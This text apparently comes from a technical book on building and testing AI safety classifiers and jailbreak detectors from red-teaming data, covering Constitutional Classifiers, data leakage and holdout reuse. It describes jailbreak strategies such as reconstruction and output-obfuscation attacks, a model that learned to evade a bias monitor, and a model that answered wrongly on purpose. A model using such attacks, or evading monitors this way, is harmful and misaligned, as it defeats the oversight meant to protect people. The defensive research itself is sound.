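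OpenAI used the same idea for images. Its classifier for DALL·E 3 tended to miss images in which only a small area was offensive, so the developers made more of these images by pasting part of a racy image into a harmless one. They also made harmless images with a harmless patch pasted into the same place, because the classifier could otherwise have learned to spot the pasted rectangle.

The table shows how the classifier improved as OpenAI made each change in turn. The middle columns give the chance that the classifier scores a random racy image above a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The last column shows how many of 64 difficult racy images the classifier caught.

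| Version | Red-team test set | Early users' test set | Difficult images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels taken mainly from prompts | 98.4% | 63.7% | 1 |
| Better training settings | 99.3% | 73.9% | 7 |
| Relabelled images | 99.1% | 81.1% | 24 |
| More relabelled images | 98.8% | 82.6% | 31 |
| Pasted images | 98.8% | 85.1% | 41 |

The first version of the classifier scored almost perfectly on the red-team test set, and later work made little difference to that score. The same version did only a little better than guessing on images from early users. A developer with only the red-team test set would have had no reason to fix the labels and would have released a classifier that caught one of the 64 difficult images.

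When there are too few examples, developers often ask a language model to write more. Ahmad and colleagues describe how open-ended red teaming of DALL·E 3 found gaps in the handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. For selected areas, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the testers' prompts and had it write similar ones. In ChatGPT, a language model rewrites a user's request before passing it to DALL·E 3. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether that model had refused each forbidden request or changed it enough to comply with the policy.

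This gave OpenAI a test that it could repeat with little effort, but every stage relied on GPT-4, which wrote the extra prompts, rewrote them as the model behind ChatGPT, and judged the result. If GPT-4 failed to recognise some kind of misleading request, it might not write examples of it or flag one that got through. The classifier also judged text before any image existed. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images from innocent prompts, which no check on the wording could have caught.

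Synthetic prompts can also be too easy. OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 requests for pictures of public figures. An early version of DALL·E 3 showed a public figure in 2.5% of the resulting images, and the launch version in none. OpenAI then tried 500 prompts from early users that it had found likely to produce public figures, and the launch version still produced them about 0.7% of the time. The users' prompts were less explicit about whom to show, which made them harder to catch.

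Synthetic training examples also need labels, and the instruction used to generate an example is a poor guide to its label. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as their labelled training set contained, and labelled each one according to the instruction or the examples they had supplied. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. Smaller batches that people had labelled and inspected improved it, especially for rare categories. Later systems, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, rely much more heavily on synthetic data.

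### Choosing a form and a threshold

A prompted language model may apply the notion of harm it learned in training instead of the written definition. Fine-tuning makes the detector follow the definition more closely, but also fits it to the quirks of the training examples. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned several classifiers on seven of their nine sources and tested them on the other two. F1 for unsafe conversations fell from 90.5 to 66.1 for Llama Guard 3 and from 91.3 to 36.9 for Qwen3Guard. Some of the drop may come from a different share of unsafe examples in the new sources, which affects F1, but the gap between the two classifiers also grew from 0.8 to 29.2 points.

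The developer sets the threshold for the detector's scores on validation data. If the red-team set consists mostly of failures, almost any low threshold looks good because there are few harmless cases to flag by mistake. A default threshold may instead be too high. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested existing safety classifiers in several domains and found substantially higher precision than recall, meaning that they tended to miss violations rather than raise false alarms. That may suit a filter whose false alarms would annoy users, but it would be a poor choice for a monitor whose alerts go to a second, more careful check.

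The right threshold also depends on how common the undesired content is. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, so for half of a detector's flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.04% or lower. If a detector flags none of 1,000 harmless examples, the developer can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.04% with the same confidence takes around 7,500 harmless examples with no false flags.

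### Building a classifier from the model's own outputs

The steps so far assume that testers have already found some failures. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, asked how to red-team a model when nobody yet has an automatic way to recognise its failures. Earlier automated methods, including the one Perez and colleagues used on DeepMind's chatbot, needed a finished classifier to guide the search. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer with such a classifier could simply use it to filter the model's outputs, so the red teaming adds little.

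One method has three stages. In the first, "explore", researchers collect a large sample of the model's outputs and cluster them by the model's activations or another numerical representation of the text. They then draw equally from each cluster so that common kinds of output do not crowd out rare ones. In the second, "establish", people read the selected outputs, decide which labels they need and apply them. The researchers add paraphrases to balance the labels and train an ensemble of five classifiers. In the third, "exploit", they use reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write prompts for the target model. They reward this second model when the ensemble classifies the target's output as harmful, and give it a further reward when its prompts differ from one another.

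Casper and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2-xl, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers. The classifier labelled less than 1% of the model's ordinary sentences as toxic. After training, the new ensemble matched its labels on more than 99% of the non-toxic sentences and 76% of the toxic ones. After the search, the original classifier labelled 31% of the model's outputs as toxic. Since the ensemble, not the original classifier, provided the search's reward, this shows that the search found more than the ensemble's mistakes. Without the reward for variety, the search kept repeating two words and produced no toxic outputs.

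In the second experiment, the researchers looked for false statements by GPT-3, a much larger model. They collected 20,000 of its factual-sounding statements and paid two people to label each one as true or false by common knowledge. Many statements turned out to be opinions, too vague to judge or obscure, so the researchers added a third label, "neither". The two labellers agreed on 60.5% of statements. On 11.7%, one chose "true" and the other "false".

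These labels record what people think is common knowledge, which is not always true. Labellers accepted the false claim that camels store water in their humps, and they marked as "neither" the correct statement that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived. A classifier trained on their labels learns both mistakes.

For comparison, Casper and colleagues trained some classifiers on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims, and others on the same GPT-3 statements labelled by ChatGPT instead of people. They ran the same search with each set of classifiers.

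| Source of labels | GPT-3's ordinary statements classified as false | Outputs classified as false after the search | What the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on GPT-3's statements | 30% | 74% | Text about US politics, resembling misinformation |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text, neither true nor false |
| ChatGPT, on GPT-3's statements | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or strings resembling code |

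Only the search that used human labels produced anything resembling false claims, although every search succeeded by the classifiers' counts and the one using CREAK did best. The other searches found text that the classifiers wrongly labelled false. CREAK contains only true and false claims, so a classifier trained on it has no suitable label for an insult or for nonsense.

The ChatGPT comparison is more informative because it changed only the labeller, keeping the same statements and the same three labels. ChatGPT agreed with the human labellers on just 54% of statements, and labelled false only about a quarter of the statements they had labelled false. Yet the classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels scored higher in testing, correctly classifying 63% of false statements and 58% of "neither" statements, against 44% and 19% for those trained on human labels. Each set of classifiers was tested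 on labels from its own labeller, so the higher scores only show that ChatGPT's labels were easier to imitate.

The experiment does not show how much the human labels helped. Casper and colleagues do not report how many outputs from the final searches people judged false, and many of the examples they print are too garbled to be claims. The researchers thought the classifiers had generalised to politics, which the human-labelled statements hardly covered, but the classifiers may have been guessing on unfamiliar text. It is safer to conclude that the ready-made labels clearly failed, and that people had to read the outputs to discover this.

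### When the label depends on intent

Labellers can check most false statements against facts, but to label a response as deceptive, they also have to judge why the model produced it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the reliable examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome.

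A misleading response may be a learned habit rather than a planned deception. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to conceal its bias or only picked up a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries would look the same either way. To tell the difference, researchers would have to vary the situation and see how the behaviour changed.

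Red teamers often get models to deceive by giving them a role to play, so it can also be unclear whether a model is deceiving or just playing the role. In one scenario from MASK, a public test of model honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House, and the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was well, but wrote its reply in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture. MASK would label the response dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they asked several models whether MASK's prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly rated them implausible, though the researchers admit that the question itself may have prompted that answer.

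A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept to that identity even under questioning. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, it nearly always returned to its real identity when told to stop role-playing. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen would be false but not a lie, and labelling it as a lie would train a detector on an incorrect label.

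Reusing examples from an earlier model makes labelling harder. In one dataset, a model counted as deceptive if it gave a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it could otherwise answer correctly. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3, a Google model, often gave the wrong answer and then openly said it had done so on purpose. This looks more like a clumsy refusal than an attempt to deceive. The same set-up might produce real deception in another model, so they advise checking the responses by hand whenever a test is used on a new model.

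Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a stated plan to mislead makes it fairly clear that the answer should be labelled deceptive. But if labellers rely on such statements, they will mark deception as honest whenever the model doesn't state its plan, and nobody will know whether the detector recognises deception or only talk of it. Researchers can also train a model to lie, but its lying may differ from deception that arises without such training. Agents that take real actions provide better evidence because their actions can contradict what they say, although Smith and colleagues warn that agents' behaviour often has several possible explanations.

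For many purposes, a developer can avoid judging intent by choosing a narrower target, such as false claims about completed work. If an assistant says it checked the library catalogue overnight, labellers can confirm from records whether it did, without deciding what it believed. Good results from a detector built on those labels would not show that it can find strategic deception.

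## What changes when a classifier is redesigned after being red-teamed?

Anthropic has published red-teaming results for two generations of the same filter, along with the weaknesses that led it to redesign the first. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second. Both filters are meant to stop people from using Anthropic's Claude models to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

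A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues worried most about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell whether an answer is right, so an occasional leaked answer would help a novice much less than a method that works nearly every time.

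### The first design

The design starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules about which content is allowed and which is forbidden. The rules allow explanations of school chemistry, for example, but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic used a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. This model wrote questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed accidental refusals. Anthropic then varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

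For the prototype, Anthropic also used automated red teaming, starting from descriptions of known techniques. The training data therefore came mostly from written rules and general knowledge of earlier attacks, and did not require a large collection of one model's failures. A developer can cover a new kind of harm by changing the rules and generating the data again.

The rules about allowed content made the classifiers more robust as well as less prone to false alarms. In one experiment, adding examples based on these rules improved robustness by more than 40%. A classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without blocking too many ordinary users, so it catches more attacks.

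Anthropic trained an input classifier to read the user's prompt and an output classifier to read the response as the model generated it. The output classifier stopped the response if its score passed a threshold. But it did not have access to the prompt, so it could miss a harmful answer that looked harmless on its own. Sharma and colleagues anticipated this and trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up coded communication.

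### Red teaming the prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got answered. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of points drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

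Over two months, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, none answered more than five.

The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical as a product. The result shows that classifiers of this kind can resist determined attackers when they refuse this much traffic, but it gives little evidence of how well a version that refused less would do.

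Some apparent successes had little to do with the classifiers. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grader, by rewording questions until they were harmless or by getting long answers that happened to mention many points on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues judged many of these answers much less useful than the unguarded model's. Another report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found a software fault that let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response.

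### The revised version and the public challenge

Anthropic's revised version used smaller classifiers, more training data and a longer list of allowed content, and covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues ran an automated test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of the prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant.

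Part of the fall in refusals came from the narrower topic. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, still far below the prototype's 44%. People who ask about chemistry would also see more refusals than average from the chemical-weapons version. It blocked 3.4% of users' chemistry questions on top of the model's own refusals, and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

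Sharma and colleagues also reran a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them, partly because participants had reworded so many questions. The prototype let through 0.5%, and the improved method, with the prototype's rules, let through even fewer. Sharma and colleagues warn that their rerun may not be representative, since nobody had been trying to beat the improved version. The people who wrote the prompts had spent two months learning what the prototype would miss, and a different classifier probably has different gaps. Dinan and colleagues had already seen a retrained classifier do well on old attacks but badly on attacks written to fool its successor.

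In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

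The classifiers in the public challenge were not necessarily weaker than those in the private programme, where participants found no universal jailbreak in two months. For most of the private programme, participants could resubmit a report only once after feedback. In the public challenge, an automated grader checked answers as people worked, and there were two fewer questions. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such grader, and that it could update its classifiers after spotting an attack. It deliberately left them unchanged during the challenge.

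### From two classifiers to one that reads both sides

Further testing showed that the first-generation classifiers were vulnerable to two types of attack. Reconstruction attacks spread a harmful request through harmless-looking text, which can get past the input classifier. Output obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer, which can get past an output classifier that isn't shown the question. Outside testers helped find such problems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing AI companies' safeguards, Davies describes how his team found attacks on Constitutional Classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix them.

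Both types of attack work because each classifier sees only one side of the conversation. Training the input classifier to notice coded communication had not fixed this, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and response together as the model writes.

Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier without special training, by running their ordinary input classifier on the whole exchange. They applied the main lesson from the red teaming by changing what the classifier reads, so they didn't have to turn the successful attacks into training examples. This kind of change may also help against unrecorded attacks that depend on separating the question from the answer.

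The attacks made the guarded model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on the hardest set of GPQA questions without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This would make a successful jailbreak less useful, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that people could find others that harm the answers less.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues had a smaller classifier screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one. In the final system, a probe on the guarded model replaces the smaller classifier and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's score for those exchanges. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they caught more recorded attacks than either did alone.

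Those recorded attacks came from red teamers whose data was not used to train the classifiers, but the researchers used the same test set to choose the best weighting of the two scores and to report the result. Equal weights did almost as well, so this probably had little effect on the result, but the final system still needed testing by people trying to beat it.

### The new rounds of red teaming

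Cunningham and colleagues ran human red teaming on four systems, including a re-implementation of the earlier pair of classifiers. Participants tried to get each system to answer eight questions. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got answers to at least six, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Model guarded | High-risk attacks found | Queries by red teamers | Finds per million queries | Production traffic refused | Compute cost (old pair = 100) |
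|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The redesigned system uses much less compute. Anthropic's blog post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The earlier figure of 23.7% was for a model that uses less compute, so the same classifier adds a larger percentage, but the table compares the systems directly and also shows a fall of more than 96%.

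The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025, which was a noisy estimate from 5,000 conversations with a different model. Compared with the re-implemented pair's 0.073%, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. All these rates are very low, though. The final system flagged about one query in 2,000 during a month of real traffic, and some of those queries may have been harmful.

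### Can the rounds be compared?

Red-teamers in each round attacked the current system, so the fall in the rate at which they found vulnerabilities is better evidence than a rerun of old prompts. The first two systems give the cleanest comparison because Cunningham and colleagues used the same kind of red-teaming programme for both and set both to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The two systems guarded different models, but the researchers argue that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

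Two finds are too few to support a firm conclusion. Given how the queries were split, the exchange classifier would have had two finds or fewer about a quarter of the time even if both systems were equally easy to break. The corresponding chance that the final system would have had at most one find is about 15%.

Together, the three newer systems had eight finds in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time, so something probably improved. However, the calculation assumes that the finds are independent, and one person can submit several related attacks. The differences among the newer systems could easily be noise.

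The pooled comparison also includes rounds with different rules. Before testing the third system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions and their checklists for practice. They raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. They also stopped deducting participants' credits for queries.

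These changes could affect the results in opposite directions. Practice material should help attackers. Lower rewards for partial success may discourage people from submitting attacks that answer only six or seven questions, which still count as high-risk. Free access may lead people to send more queries for each idea, which would lower the rate per query even if the classifier were no stronger. The new questions could be easier or harder. In the prototype's red teaming, the hardest question had four successful reports and the easiest had more than 30.

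*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens this kind of problem to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. More patients wouldn't help, because the two numbers measure different things. The paper argues that researchers comparing attack success rates need to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks represent and what resources the attackers have. The grading must also measure success accurately under that definition.

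The grading method alone can change the result of a comparison. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight methods of judging harm to identical model outputs, and in one comparison the choice of method affected which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models and one set of prompts. Anthropic's tests also used different grading standards. In the prototype's red teaming, an answer had to earn half of the unguarded model's score to count as a successful attack. In the automated test of the revised version, it had to cover a quarter of the unguarded model's topics and pass some further checks. The 4.4% success rate from that test therefore can't be compared with the results from human attackers.

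Time to the first success is also misleading here. The final system's only high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, longer than the first one took on any of the other three systems. But the earliest of 13 attacks will usually be found sooner than a single attack, even if the systems are equally strong.

A fairer test would randomly assign attackers to the old and new systems during the same weeks, with the same questions and rewards. Ganguli and colleagues randomly assigned their crowdworkers to different models. The developer would have to pay people to attack a system it plans to retire, but any difference in results would be much easier to attribute to the redesign.

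### What a failed search is worth

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. How much this counts for depends on whether the same search would have found one in a weaker system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the idea as a ratio. If a search finds a problem with probability *q*₁ in an unsafe system and *q*₀ in a safe one, then after *n* independent searches that find nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

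((1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀))ⁿ.

If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, one failed search cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. If both are 0.9, a failed search leaves the odds unchanged, so a 90% success rate alone doesn't make a failed search informative.

The results for the old pair give a rough estimate of how likely Anthropic's search was to succeed. Participants made 695,000 queries to the old pair and found four attacks that drew answers to all eight questions. If the final system were no stronger, the 198,000 queries sent to it would have produced about 1.1 such attacks on average, with a 32% chance of none. Finding none is therefore modest evidence of improvement, and strong evidence would require a much longer search.

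Other attackers may find jailbreaks that these participants missed. No one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that made the third system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute also reported what it believed was the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

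Making a model harder to jailbreak can still be a real gain. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Having one team test both models reduces the variation between attackers, although the team's skills and tools can also change in six months.

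A search for universal jailbreaks can also miss failures that matter to other people. In June 2026 the US government issued a directive to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a jailbreak. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that Anthropic called the jailbreak "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and still claimed that nobody had found a universal one for Mythos.

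## Can a detector be tested on the failures it was built from?

A detector's test score is useful for estimating how well the detector will do on new cases. The estimate is reliable only if the test cases did not influence how the developer built the detector. This is hard to arrange with red-teaming data because confirmed failures are scarce and developers want them for both building and testing.

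Test cases can influence a detector if the developer trains on them, trains on near-copies of them, or keeps adjusting the design after looking at the test results. In each case, the score will tend to overstate how well the detector handles new failures.

### The same examples in training and test

If a test example is also in the training data, a classifier can get it right by memorizing it. This overlap is seldom deliberate. It tends to happen when developers gather training data from many public collections, one of which contains somebody else's test set.

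*Baszta* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish, reports an accident of this kind. Before testing the classifier on public benchmarks, its developers searched the training data for every benchmark item, ignoring capitalisation and spacing. The training data contained 899 of the 900 items in the test set of a benchmark called PL-Guard, and 765 of the 900 in its adversarial test set. PL-Guard's careful labelling had made it a good test but also attractive as training data, and nobody noticed the overlap until this search. The developers stopped using PL-Guard as a test. They removed the shared items from two other benchmarks with a partial overlap before reporting scores.

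A detector can get a perfect score by memorising examples. According to *GuardNet* (2026), an existing detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data. On JBB-Behaviors, a set published after the detector's release, its F1 was 0.000 because it caught none of the harmful prompts. *GuardNet* treats the contrast as evidence of memorisation, which may well explain the perfect score, but the zero probably has another cause as well. JBB-Behaviors consists of plainly worded requests, some harmful and some harmless, so a detector that looks for attackers' tricks would find little to flag.

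Prompted language models can have the same problem. The developer may copy a few test cases into the instructions as examples. The general-purpose model may also have been trained on a public benchmark, which the developer usually cannot check.

### Near-copies of one attack

A search for identical text, like the one in *Baszta*, misses the near-copies that are common in red-teaming data.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a public release of 12 jailbreak families in which one family's prompts all contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the characters added after it. A detector could appear to recognise the attack when it had only learned to recognise that request. The researchers therefore built 850 new prompts with the same attack construction but a different request in each. They also ran the requests without the added characters, which helps separate a reaction to the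 topic from a reaction to the attack. All 850 prompts belong to one attack family, so they can't show whether a detector would recognise a different method.

Dividing the records at random usually leaves near-copies of test records in the training data. Suppose a developer puts a random fifth of a large collection in the test set and trains on the rest. If a test record comes from a family of five near-copies, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training data is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. Even for a family of two, the chance is 80%.

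Suppose 90% of the attacks in a test set belong to the same families as attacks in the training data, and the detector catches 95% of those but only 40% of the rest. Its measured recall will be 89.5%, but its recall will be 40% when an attacker invents a new method.

One way to measure the effect is to hold out a whole data source at a time. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this with probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. It compared leaving out an entire dataset with ordinary cross-validation, in which researchers pool the examples, repeatedly split them at random and test on the part left out of training. Across four language models, random splits gave scores 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on a measure of how well a probe ranks attacks above harmless prompts. For individual datasets, the gap in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 points.

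This was partly because the probes had learned to recognise datasets. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only ordinary questions, a probe can predict the label by recognising the source. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features that the study examined were such shortcuts. They help in a random test, where every source appears in both the training and test data, but may be useless on prompts from other sources.

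*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) split one collection of jailbreaks in two ways. One split mixed all nine sources at random, while the other used four sources for training and validation and kept five for testing. The random split is still a relevant test if a developer mainly expects people to reuse prompts that are already circulating online. To claim that the detector catches new attacks, the developer needs the test on unfamiliar sources.

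Results from the stricter test need careful interpretation too. In that study, the test set built from unfamiliar sources contained far more jailbreaks than harmless prompts, which changes precision and F1 even if the detector stays the same. The definition of harmful can also differ between sources, so a detector may score lower for applying the definition it was given.

### Repeated choices on one test set

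Even if a developer keeps every test example and all related examples out of training, using the test results to decide what to do next can inflate the score.

Suppose a developer writes 50 versions of a detector's prompt and runs each on the same 100 test cases. Suppose also that every version has a true accuracy of 80% and that their errors are independent. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or four percentage points. Any single version has about a 2.5% chance of scoring 88% or more, but there is about a 72% chance that at least one of the 50 will. On average, the best score will be about 89%.

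The developer would choose that version and report its score, which is about nine points too high. On 100 fresh cases, the chosen version would average 80%. The table gives the expected best score for different numbers of equally good detectors.

| Detectors tried | Best score on 100 cases | Best score on 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 86% | 82% |
| 50 | 89% | 83% |

More test cases reduce the inflation considerably. The example also exaggerates the problem in one respect, because 50 versions of the same instructions would share many of their errors. If three-quarters of the variation in their scores were shared, the expected inflation would be about half as large.

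The example also understates the problem, because real developers do not write all their versions in advance. They look at the results, read the cases the detector missed, change the instructions and try again. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this is harder to correct for.

A holdout works because the detector does not depend on it. For a single detector chosen without looking at *n* randomly drawn holdout cases, the chance that its measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by *τ* or more is at most

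2e^(−2τ²n).

With 1,000 cases, the chance of an error of five points or more is at most 1.3%. A developer testing 50 detectors from a fixed list can multiply this limit by 50 and collect more cases to lower it again.

There is no fixed list if each result influences the next design. Dwork and colleagues solve this by counting the information that has passed from the holdout to the developer. If the answers so far fit into *k* bits, they could have led to at most 2ᵏ different detectors, and the developer has to allow for all of them. Ten yes-or-no answers could lead to 1,024 detectors. Multiplying 1.3% by 1,024 gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. To get back to 1.3%, the developer would need about 2,390 cases instead of 1,000.

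This calculation covers the worst case, so exceeding the limit does not mean the score is wrong. But a developer who reads the text of every missed case learns far more about the holdout than they would from ten yes-or-no answers.

Dwork and colleagues also ran an experiment to show that the danger arises in practice. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, and split them equally between a training set and a holdout. The numbers were unrelated to the labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

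An imaginary analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training set, then checked each one on the holdout. The analyst kept only those whose correlations had the same direction in both sets and exceeded a minimum strength. A simple classifier that combined the 500 strongest scored over 63% on both sets, although it would do no better than chance on new data.

Checking each correlation on the holdout biased the final test, though it sounds like good practice. Some of the random numbers happened to match the holdout's labels slightly more often than not, and the check selected those. The final score on the same holdout therefore reflected 500 small coincidences rather than skill. The training score was not well above the holdout score, so the usual warning sign of overfitting was missing. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation would not have solved the problem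 either.

Someone improving the false-claim detector could gradually make the same mistake by keeping every new instruction that raises its test score. Some of those instructions will describe real features of false claims, but others will only fit the cases in the test set.

The paper proposes limiting what the developer learns from the holdout. The developer can query it only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. If the training and holdout scores are close, the algorithm reports only that they are close. If they differ, it gives the holdout score with random noise added, and it stops answering after a set number of such cases. In the experiment on random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave a valid estimate of accuracy.

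The same guarantee would be hard to get from most red-teaming collections. The proof requires randomly drawn, independent records, but a few prolific attackers can write most of a collection, as in Anthropic's from 2022. A few hundred confirmed failures are also too few to tolerate much noise. Developers may find it simpler to seal part of the data until the design is final.

### Public prompts and new prompts

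Outsiders seldom know which examples a company used to train a detector or to choose between versions. They can look for signs of leakage by comparing the detector's scores on published and unpublished prompts.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (November 2025) tested ten freely available guard models (fine-tuned classifiers such as Llama Guard) on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell by 57.2 points to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young describes it as the model that generalised best.

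However, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A detector that flagged nothing would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set without having overfitted. Recall on the harmful prompts gives a fairer comparison. The last two columns below estimate it from Young's overall results, with ranges that allow for a detector classifying anywhere from none to all of the 10 harmless new prompts correctly.

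| Guard model | Public accuracy | New accuracy | Fall, in points | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

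The change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's drop in score. The model missed most harmful prompts in both sets, and its score on the public set came largely from passing harmless ones. The change explains almost none of the drop for Qwen3Guard, whose recall fell from about 90% to about a third. Even with only 145 new prompts, the margin of error Young gives is 8.2 points either way, which is much too small to account for that fall.

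The small fall in Granite's score is weak evidence that it generalises well. It flagged 49.9% of all the harmful prompts and, according to Young, let only 12.5% through. The rest, more than a third, apparently got no usable verdict. In 11.1% of its responses, the model answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Its score may have stayed steady mostly because it failed to give verdicts about equally often on both sets.

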